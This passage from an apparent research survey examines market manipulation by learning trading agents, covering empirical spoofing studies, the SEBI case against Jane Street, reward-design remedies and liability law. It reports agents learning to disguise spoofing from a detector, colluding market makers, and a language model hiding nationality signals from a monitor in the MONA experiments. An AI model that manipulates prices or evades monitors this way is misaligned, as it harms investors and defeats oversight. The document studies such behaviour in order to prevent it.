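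The number of cases also depends on the regulator's resources. The SEC's budget grew by 70% between 2002 and 2003, to $745 million. The agency brought 30% more administrative proceedings of all kinds, but the number of civil court actions did not change.

*Stock Price Manipulation: Prevalence and Determinants* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2014) tries to account for undetected cases by jointly estimating the chance that a closing price is manipulated and the chance that a regulator detects and prosecutes the manipulation. It estimates that about 1% of closing prices are manipulated and that regulators prosecute only a small fraction of these cases. Manipulation was most likely in stocks with medium to low liquidity and large differences in what investors know, and much of it happened at the end of a month or quarter. Because nobody observes the undetected cases, the estimate depends on assumptions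 about what makes detection more likely.

### Brokers in Pakistan

Complete trading records avoid the problem of relying on prosecutions. Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian's 2005 study *Unchecked Intermediaries* uses such records, which cover every broker's daily trades in each stock on Pakistan's main stock exchange over 32 months.

The records don't show whether a broker was trading for itself or for clients, so Khwaja and Mian inferred this from the pattern of trades. A broker with many clients often buys and sells the same stock on the same day, whereas a broker trading for itself usually does only one or the other.

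Khwaja and Mian found that brokers trading for themselves earned annual returns 50 to 90 percentage points higher than outside investors did. The data suggested a scheme in which brokers traded a stock back and forth among themselves when its price was low, which raised the price and attracted positive-feedback traders. The brokers then sold, and those traders bore the losses when the price fell. Neither good market timing nor payment for supplying liquidity could explain the gap in returns. On conservative estimates, the scheme accounted for almost half of the brokers' total earnings.

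This is the best field evidence for the mechanism in Ohashi's model and shows that a group can sustain such a scheme for years. But the brokers knew each other and worked in a poorly policed market. Learning programs that can coordinate only through prices would have much more trouble stopping each other from selling early.

### Spoofing in Korea and Canada

In *Microstructure-Based Manipulation* (2013), Eun Jung Lee, Kyong Shik Eom and Kyung Suh Park studied spoofing using Korean data that identified individual accounts. At the time, the Korea Exchange showed traders the total quantity of buy and sell orders in the book, including orders far from the current price. A spoofer could therefore make demand look much stronger than it was by posting a huge buy order at a price nobody was likely to accept.

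The study counted an order as spoofing if it was unusually large, far from the market price, and withdrawn after the trader placed an order on the other side. Traders who did this made substantial extra profits. They mostly chose volatile, low-priced shares in small companies with poor managerial transparency, and about half of the spoofing orders accompanied day trading. This kind of spoofing fell drastically when the exchange changed what it disclosed. The order total it had previously displayed let spoofers influence other traders with almost no risk of a fill, which is when spoofing is most profitable in theory.

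Spoofing in a faster market without this disclosure rule is harder to identify. Brogaard and colleagues looked for it in the orders for 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011. Their data also identify traders by code. They first pick out orders that might be false, such as buy orders that the trader later cancels, and then match each one to possible genuine orders from the same trader on the other side. To count as spoofing, the false order must meet six conditions:

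- The trader eventually cancels it.
- It improves on the best price on its side of the book.
- It arrives within a second after the genuine order.
- It is larger than the genuine order.
- The trader cancels it within a second after the genuine order trades or disappears.
- The trader makes no trades in the same direction as the false order during the second in which it arrives.

The average stock had 128 spoofing attempts a day, of which five succeeded, meaning that the genuine order traded. Those orders might have traded without the spoofing. Brogaard and colleagues consider their count too low because their conditions are so strict. The count could also include some honest traders who changed their minds quickly, though a separate test suggests that the measure isn't just picking up ordinary market making.

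These figures can't show whether spoofing was profitable. A 4% success rate could be enough to make money if failed attempts cost nothing, but the most expensive failures are false orders that somebody accepts, and the first condition excludes them from the figures.

Spoofing was more common in Canadian stocks that were larger, traded more and cost more to trade, as measured by effective spreads. The Korean spoofers preferred small companies. The results differ partly because the Canadian sample leaves out penny stocks and days with little trading. Within that sample, spoofing was most common when prices were moderately efficient, which Brogaard and colleagues see as support for Williams and Skrzypacz's prediction that it peaks in the middle.

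Days with more spoofing also had higher volatility, wider effective spreads and less accurate prices. But spoofers choose when and where to trade, so the poor conditions might have attracted them. To test whether spoofing caused these conditions, Brogaard and colleagues used SEC announcements about manipulation cases. Nearly half of the Canadian companies also had shares listed in the United States, where the SEC has authority. In the five days after an announcement, spoofing in these companies' shares fell relative to spoofing in companies listed only in Canada. Market quality for the cross-listed companies also improved relative to the others, which implies that spoofing had been causing some of the harm.

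This estimate assumes that the announcements affected market quality only through spoofing. They may also have discouraged other kinds of manipulation, in which case the estimate overstates the effect of spoofing. The fall in spoofing is still evidence that the threat of prosecution deters some traders, at least for a few days.

Brogaard and colleagues also cite Wang's 2019 study of Taiwanese futures, which found that spoofing was profitable. Together with the Korean results, this suggests that some spoofers make money in real markets, not only in simulated ones.

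### Jane Street and Indian index options

On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating share indices to profit from options. An option to buy (a call) gains value when the index rises, and an option to sell (a put) gains value when it falls. SEBI temporarily barred the firm from the Indian market and ordered it to hand over ₹48.4 billion (about $567 million), which the regulator called unlawful gains from 21 days of trading. Jane Street had made about ₹365 billion ($4.3 billion) in India between January 2023 and March 2025.

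SEBI's main example was January 17, 2024, when weekly options on Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares, were about to expire. The index had opened sharply lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. These are the trades that SEBI described:

| Period | Bank shares and their futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:46 | Bought ₹43.7 billion | Built positions that gain if the index falls, equivalent to ₹321 billion |
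| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold ₹53.7 billion | Profited as the index fell |
| Result for the day | Lost ₹0.6 billion | Gained ₹7.3 billion |

According to SEBI, the morning purchases held the index up so that Jane Street could sell calls for more and buy puts for less. The afternoon sales then pushed the index down. The profit on options was about 12 times the loss on shares and futures. SEBI alleged that on other days the firm traded heavily towards the close to move the index in favour of its expiring options.

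If SEBI was right, the size of the options market made this worthwhile. Trading in Bank Nifty options that day was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the underlying shares, so a trader could hold an options position that was very large relative to the cost of moving the index.

Jane Street denied manipulation and said it had been doing basic index arbitrage, which keeps the prices of related assets in line. If options imply a higher value for an index than its shares do, an arbitrageur can take a bearish position in options, buy the shares, and profit as the gap closes. This would involve the same morning purchases and afternoon sales. The loss on the shares doesn't distinguish manipulation from arbitrage either, because any trader who owns shares as a hedge loses money on them when the index falls.

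The relative size of the two positions is stronger evidence for SEBI's case. In a pure arbitrage the two sides are about equal, so a fall in the index costs roughly as much on the shares as it earns on the options. Jane Street's options position was more than seven times its purchases of shares and futures, which left about ₹277 billion exposed to the direction of the index. But this doesn't prove manipulation. The firm might have expected the index to fall, or sold options to eager buyers faster than it could buy shares to match. Comparing option and share prices at the time of each purchase would show how much of the trading the arbitrage could explain, and internal messages might show the purpose of the rest.

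SEBI also said that Jane Street had continued after the National Stock Exchange cautioned it in February 2025. The order was interim, so its findings were provisional. Jane Street put the disputed money into escrow that July, and SEBI lifted the trading ban. In September the firm appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents it needed for its defence. If the allegations are correct, the case shows that price-linked manipulation can pay far more than the small-company schemes in Aggarwal and Wu's sample.

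### Whether a deployed program has learned to manipulate

No regulator appears to have confirmed a case in which a deployed trading program learned to manipulate a market without instruction. In the known cases of automated manipulation, people designed the strategy.

Brogaard and colleagues used court cases, including *United States v. Coscia*, to define spoofing. Michael Coscia hired a programmer to build software that placed large orders in futures markets and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. The programmer testified that these orders were meant as decoys. Coscia made about $1.4 million in under three months in 2011, and in 2015 he became the first person a US jury convicted of spoofing. In 2014, Athena Capital Research paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that its program, Gravy, had moved the closing prices of thousands of stocks by trading rapidly in the last two seconds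 of the day. The largest spoofing penalty that Brogaard and colleagues mention is JPMorgan's $920 million in 2020, which also concerned human traders.

The absence of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no trading program has learned to manipulate a real market. Trading records show what a program did but not how it came to do it. To establish that the program had learned the strategy, an investigator would also need its reward, its training history and its developers' instructions. A firm that discovered the problem first might switch the program off without reporting it. Learning programs may also have had few opportunities to manipulate markets so far, because firms have been slow to let them trade freely.

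### How much freedom firms give AI

Markets have been largely automated for years, but most of that automation follows rules that people wrote or approved. AI that chooses its own trades is much less common. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports on a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. It found that 86% of the firms used AI, but they still made limited use of it for autonomous trading and for carrying out orders.

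*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November 2026 that professional traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in that forecast, though the survey of firms had similar findings. The main exceptions are people outside the large institutions who give language models cryptocurrency accounts, which are usually too small to move a price profitably.

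The Bank of England has become more concerned as the systems have improved. Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, that trading programs based on neural networks might learn to amplify shocks because doing so is profitable. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that time from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

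By June 2026, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden was saying that having a person oversee every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). Hall returned to the subject on November 11, 2026, in his speech "Principals and Agents", and said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning about volatility and liquidity that month. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the committee looked at what might happen when many agents respond to the same information or interact across firms.

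These warnings are about what agents could do and don't show that any have done it. The Bank is also running simulations and scenario tests. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that they focus on herding, so they may reveal more about agents that accidentally trade alike than about one that moves the price on purpose.

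## Rewards, limits and laws that change the optimum

An agent does better by manipulating than by following its best honest plan if

gain from moving the price + gain on price-linked holdings > cost of moving the price + detection probability × fine

Each remedy changes at least one of these terms. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe manipulation by a learner as a form of reward misspecification, meaning that the reward leaves out something the designer wanted. That description fits a firm that wants to obey the law but didn't include this in the reward. If a firm cares only about money, its reward is accurate, and only outsiders have a reason to change the calculation.

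### Fines

Let G be the extra profit over the best honest plan, p the probability that a regulator detects the manipulation, and F the fine. Manipulation stays optimal while

G > p × F

The 2020 spoofing model by Cartea and colleagues gives a value for G. A trader has five minutes to sell 9,000 Intel shares in 30 lots of 300. Without spoofing, it sells 24 lots with market orders and six with limit orders. If it faces no fine and everybody trusts the order book, it earns $3,639 more on average by spoofing. It then sells 24 lots with limit orders and 15 with market orders, having bought nine extra lots when its false bids filled. The share price ends up about 52 cents higher. Nobody in the model becomes suspicious, so the gain in a real market would probably be smaller.

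If the regulator detects one such sale in 20, a fine of $73,000 is enough to make spoofing unprofitable. If it detects one in 1,000, the fine has to exceed $3.6 million.

Making a manipulator hand back its profit is not enough to deter it. If the regulator catches manipulation with probability p, the expected penalty on a profit of G is p × G, which is less than G unless detection is certain. The fine has to be more than 1/p times the profit, or more than 20 times if the regulator catches one case in 20. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, so at that detection rate, a firm with $500,000 has no financial reason to give up a manipulation worth more than $25,000.

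An agent may also be able to reduce p. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes a simulation in which an order-generating program learned to disguise spoofing as ordinary market making. When the researchers trained it against a second program that tried to detect spoofing, it eventually became an honest market maker. Cartea and colleagues (2023) found that two market makers whose algorithms learned while trading against each other could coordinate, with one taking advantage of the other's false orders. A detector that checks each trader separately for a false order and an opposite trade would miss this.

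### Fines that a learner never meets

A reinforcement learner responds only to the rewards it receives. If nobody subtracts fines from those rewards during training, the expected fine, p × F, is zero in the learner's calculation, whatever the legal penalty. When a regulator fines the firm after deployment, the program's behavior changes only if the firm retrains it, restricts it or switches it off.

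Adding realistic fines to the training may not work either. Suppose a simulator fines one spoofing attempt in 1,000, and an agent spoofs once in each of 500 training episodes. The agent has a 61% chance of never being fined. The developer can solve this by subtracting the expected fine from the reward for every attempt. For a $5 million fine, that is $5,000 per attempt, more than the $3,639 gain in the Intel example. But the developer then has to recognise every attempt, and Byrd's learned recogniser shows how much an imperfect detector can miss.

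A language model can respond to a warning it has only read. The sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment did so when the chief executive wasn't also pressuring them.

### Valuing holdings at the price without the agent

A developer can also remove the agent's reason to move the price. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to find such reasons, using a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and link the agent's decision to its reward. The agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. For a trader, one such path runs from its orders through the price to the value of its account.

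Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends posts and receives a reward for clicks. It may learn to change users' opinions so that their clicks become easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original opinions, so that changing those opinions does not increase its reward.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this to decisions over many steps. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, and they give the market price of an asset as one example. Their agent's reward counts only those effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, the developer replaces the actual price with an estimate of what the price would have been otherwise. There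 are three ways to get one:

- simulate the market with a trusted default policy, such as not trading
- forecast how the price normally changes
- freeze the price at its value before the agent acted

Freezing the price is simplest, but the agent then earns nothing for predicting price changes.

In the earlier example, the trader held 100,000 contracts that pay the closing price, and its best plan before trading costs was to buy 100,000 shares. If its reward instead values the contracts at what the closing price would have been without its purchases, the best plan is to buy no shares, because buying them costs money and adds nothing to the value of the contracts.

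This works only if the estimate is good. Suppose the developer takes the actual closing price and subtracts a fraction a of the agent's true impact. The reward for buying q shares is then

(1 − a)λNq − λq²/2

and the best purchase is (1 − a)N. If the developer subtracts 80% of the impact, the agent still buys 20,000 shares. If the developer subtracts 120%, the agent sells 20,000 shares, because its reward now rises when it pushes the price down. To avoid this, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt require an estimate that doesn't depend on anything the agent's action affects. The actual closing price fails that requirement.

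Such an estimate is hard to check because nobody can rerun a real trading day with one trader removed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that experiments alone generally can't identify these effects over more than one step, although a simulator or further assumptions can make this possible.

### What the correction hides

Valuing leftover holdings this way does not change the reward for a round trip, which ends with no holdings, so the developer also has to change the prices at which the reward records the agent's trades. The table applies two such changes to the √v example, in which the trader buys four units one at a time and sells them together.

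| How the reward records trades | Four purchases | One sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the actual prices | −8 | +12 | +4 |
| At the price without the agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At that price, plus each order's own impact | −2 | −4 | −6 |

The second method removes the profit from manipulation but also removes every cost of trading. Suppose an agent correctly expects the $40 stock from the first section to rise by eight cents. With λ at $0.000004, its best order is 10,000 shares, which earns $400 after price impact. If its reward ignores impact, each extra share seems to add eight cents, so the agent will buy as many as it can. With a limit of 50,000 shares, the agent appears to make $4,000 but loses $6,000.

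The third method charges the agent for each order's own effect on the price but not for the lasting effects of earlier orders. An agent selling four units one at a time is therefore charged 2, when the true cost is 8. If impact fades, the agent also has no reason to wait between orders, so it may sell too quickly and lose money for its owner.

An agent with no reason to move the price can still move it by accident. The agent that bought 50,000 shares raised the price by 20 cents, while an ordinary profit-seeker raised it by four cents. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it. In their simulation of a recommendation system, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

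*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) goes further, counting such side effects as incentives for influence and questioning whether accidental effects are less harmful than deliberate ones. This criticism is especially relevant to trading because, under an ordinary profit objective, price impact is usually a cost that keeps orders small. An agent that ignores it may distort prices more. The correction is safest for price-linked contracts, where the developer can remove the gain on the contracts and still charge the agent the actual prices of its trades.

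### The benchmark an agent is scored against

Many execution programs are designed to beat a benchmark rather than maximise profit. If a program's own trades affect the benchmark, it can improve its score by making the benchmark worse.

Suppose a program has to sell 100,000 shares, and its score is its average sale price minus the closing price. Each share sold lowers the price by $0.00001, this impact disappears between orders, and the last order is at the close. If the program sells in ten orders of 10,000 shares, its average sale price is five cents below the starting price and the closing price is ten cents below it, for a score of five cents. With two orders of 50,000 shares, the average sale price is 25 cents below the starting price and the closing price is 50 cents below it. The score rises to 25 cents, although the client has lost $25,000 to price impact instead of $5,000.

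The developer can fix this by using the arrival price, the price just before the program's first order. The two plans then score minus five cents and minus 25 cents, which matches their cost to the client. But the score also includes price changes caused by news during the sale. If news typically moves the price by 80 cents, the developer would need more than 100 sales under each plan to detect the 20-cent difference reliably. Using the day's average market price instead removes much of this noise, but that average includes the program's own trades. With the arrival price, a seller also still benefits from pushing the price up partway through the sale.

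### A shorter planning horizon

Buying in order to sell later makes sense only to an agent that values later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to maximise only the reward for the current step. So that the agents still act sensibly over longer periods, that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this judgement on what happens afterwards. A trading agent could learn to split a pension fund's order over a day because its overseer understands the reason, but it would have no incentive to learn a manipulation that the overseer didn't see as useful.

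In one of the *MONA* experiments, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to signal nationality through its wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality found almost nothing. When the model was trained with the shorter horizon, its decisions did not depend on nationality.

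The hidden signals returned when the approval score came from having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. Manipulation would probably return in the same way if a trading overseer approved each purchase based on its simulated final profit.

A short horizon doesn't stop manipulation that pays off in a single step, and can even encourage it. In the √v example, the first purchase costs 0.5 and leaves the agent with a unit priced at 1. If the reward counts holdings at the market price, the agent immediately earns 0.5. The second purchase earns 1.5, because it also raises the value of the first unit. An agent that looks only one step ahead will keep buying without considering how it will sell. The developer would have to combine a short horizon with a reward that values holdings at the price there would have been without the agent's trades.

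The method also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems. The method removes an incentive created by training, but a language model may have learned how to run a pump and dump before that training starts.

### Limits on positions and orders

A position limit reduces the gain on price-linked holdings. To remove the incentive to manipulate, the limit has to be no higher than c/λ, which was 2,000 contracts in the earlier example but would be 400 if the market were only a fifth as deep just before the close. A trader might get around the limit by using several accounts, and a single limit for everyone also restricts dealers who need large positions to hedge.

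Limits on cancellations make false orders riskier. In the earlier spoofing example, a false order for 10,000 shares saved the trader $10 and was profitable if its chance of filling was below 5%. Suppose the order has a 1% chance of filling each second. A spoofer who cancels after one second makes money. If the exchange requires orders to stay in the book for at least six seconds, the chance rises to nearly 6% and spoofing loses money. But honest traders also can't cancel a new quote for six seconds, even if news makes it wrong, and will probably quote wider spreads to cover the losses.

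A developer can go further and take away the agent's limit orders. That stopped spoofing in Byrd's simulation, but an agent without limit orders can't be a market maker.

### Separating trading from price-linked holdings

A firm can exclude profits and losses on its derivatives from the reward of the program that trades the shares. The program then bears the cost of moving the share price but gets none of the resulting gain on the derivatives.

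Even if a program's reward excludes the firm's derivatives, the way the firm chooses between programs can bring back the incentive to manipulate. Suppose the firm tests 20 versions and keeps the one that was running when the whole firm made the most money. If one version happened to trade heavily near the close, the firm may have profited on its derivatives and will then favour that version. Separating the program from the derivatives also makes hedging harder, because the program can't hedge a position without knowing its size.

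### Market rules

Batch auctions were enough to stop spoofing in the simulations by Liu and colleagues. But a spoofer could respond by cancelling just before each match, so the exchange may also have to ban late cancellations or match orders at random times. The exchange could instead hide part of the order book, which reduces the effect of a false order but gives honest traders less information.

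Neither rule removes the incentive to manipulate a benchmark by trading. Batch auctions already set many closing prices, and in Zhang's model traders manipulate a settlement price set by such an auction.

| Remedy | What it changes | Type of manipulation it targets | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Expected penalty | Any that the regulator can detect | Low detection, or no fine in training |
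| Prices without the agent | Gain from moving the price | Round trips and price-linked holdings | Poor estimates and hidden trading costs |
| Arrival price | Gain from moving the score's benchmark | Execution programs | Noisy scores |
| Shorter horizon | Value of later profits | Round trips and other multi-step plans | Single-step manipulation |
| Position limit | Gain on price-linked holdings | Benchmark manipulation | Split accounts and blocked hedges |
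| Minimum time in the book | Risk that a false order fills | Spoofing | Wider spreads |
| Separate trading program | Gain on price-linked holdings | Benchmark manipulation | Selection by the firm's total profit |
| Batch auction | Risk that a false order fills | Spoofing | No effect on benchmark incentives |

### Intent in American law, effects in European law

The fine in the inequality matters only if the law applies to what the agent did. American law mostly depends on what the trader intended. The Commodity Exchange Act covers futures and other derivatives. According to Milbank's *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets*, the government traditionally had to prove four things to establish manipulation under it:

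- the accused could influence market prices
- the accused specifically intended to do so
- prices were artificial
- the accused caused the artificial prices

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a ban on spoofing, which it defines as making a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" before execution.

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that keep a price at an artificial level. The regulator doesn't have to prove intent. Traders have a defence if they acted for legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the authorities accept. A separate directive requires EU countries to make serious manipulation a crime, but only when it is intentional.

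Suppose a firm gave a real trading program the same ordinary actions and the same reward for profit as Byrd's agent, and it learned to spoof. An American prosecutor would struggle to show that anybody intended to cancel the orders, because nobody designed them as decoys, unlike the orders in Michael Coscia's case. Under the EU regulation, however, the misleading signals could be enough to penalize the firm.

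The program that buys 10,000 shares over ten days and then sells them is hard to classify under both legal systems, because its trades are real and a pension fund investing new contributions sends dealers the same signal. Under the EU rule, the fund could point to a legitimate reason for buying, so the trader's purpose becomes relevant again.

### A program that nobody told to manipulate

*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) argues that opaque learning programs can undermine market-abuse laws that rely on intent and causation. If even the developers can't explain why a program placed an order, a court will struggle to identify a purpose. Causation is also hard to prove when several programs react to one another.

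In *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime*, Azzutti doubts that EU law provides a credible deterrent either. Trading is spread across many countries and venues, which makes manipulation harder to detect, and self-learning programs make it harder to decide who is liable. The firms responsible therefore don't bear the full consequences of the harm.

One reply is that investigators can infer a program's purpose by experiment, which they can't do with a person. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention in terms of why an agent chose its policy. It distinguishes this from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over a variable. The distinction matters here because a pension fund's orders also affect its wealth through the price, although the fund doesn't trade in order to move the price.

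An investigator could retrain a copy of the program in a simulated market where other traders ignore its false orders. If it stops placing the large orders that it used to cancel, it was probably placing them to influence other traders. Retraining is essential because a program that no longer learns may keep placing the orders after they stop working. The simulation also has to be realistic in other respects, or the program may change its behavior for unrelated reasons.

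The law can also make the firm that deploys the program liable regardless of intent. Suppose proper testing costs $200,000 and an untested program has a 10% chance of learning to manipulate. If it does, the regulator has a 20% chance of catching it and fining the firm $20 million. Ignoring any profit from manipulation, skipping the test costs the firm $400,000 on average, so testing is worthwhile. If the regulator has to prove intent, the firm may be safer not finding out whether its program manipulates. Rules that cover recklessness partly remove this incentive. For example, Rule 180.1 of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission covers reckless as well as intentional use of manipulative devices.

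Cartea and colleagues explain that EU rules already require firms to test that their algorithms don't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. In the United States, developers of trading algorithms must register as securities traders. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM), treats manipulation and poor explainability as risks of these systems and lists EU testing rules that poor explainability could affect.

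A test against recorded prices would miss manipulation, and a program that keeps learning can change after it passes. Kurshan and colleagues therefore propose continuous checks at four levels: beside each program, across the firm, at the regulator and by independent auditors. The firm-level check would combine orders from all the firm's programs, so it could catch two of them spoofing together. They illustrate the design with earlier spoofing studies but don't test whether the full system works.

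Recent changes deal more with detection and oversight than with the definition of manipulation. The EU's Listing Act of 2024 requires some national regulators to exchange order data across borders from 2026, which should make manipulation across several markets easier to detect. In Britain, the Bank of England signalled new rules for AI agents in June 2026. Neither settles whose intent counts when a program learns to manipulate by itself.

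### Market making and hedging

A common objection is that any rule strict enough to stop manipulation will also stop legitimate market making and hedging. Simple arithmetic supports this for some rules. In the spoofing example, a fee of a tenth of a cent per cancelled share would cost the spoofer $10 and wipe out its saving. But an honest market maker that cancels 19 shares for every one it trades, because it has to keep updating its quotes, would pay 1.9 cents per share traded. If the spread is one cent, it earns only half a cent per share before the fee, so it would have to stop or quote a much wider spread.

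Automatic penalties have a similar problem if manipulation is rare. Suppose one order sequence in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 95% of manipulative sequences but also flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 sequences, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so more than nine in ten penalties would fall on honest traders.

Changing the reward can also damage the service a market maker provides. In García Arenas's model, a program that is penalized heavily enough for holding inventory never spoofs. But market makers are useful because they hold inventory until another trader wants it, and this program would use market orders to get rid of it quickly.

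The objection is weaker against rules that use information about the trader's holdings or goals. A spoofer and a market maker may send the same orders, but a firm can change how much its program gains from misleading others while still allowing it to cancel orders.

Hedging still involves a trade-off between price distortion and risk. The dealer who promised a client 100,000 shares at the closing price gained $50,000, at the client's expense, by buying them near the close. If the reward uses the closing price without the dealer's purchases, the same trades appear to lose $50,000, so the program will spread them over the day. The client then pays a less distorted price, but the dealer takes more risk. If the price typically moves by 80 cents between morning and close, buying everything in the morning exposes the dealer to a typical gain or loss of $80,000. The dealer could charge the client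 a fee for that risk, which would make the cost of the hedge visible without moving the closing price.
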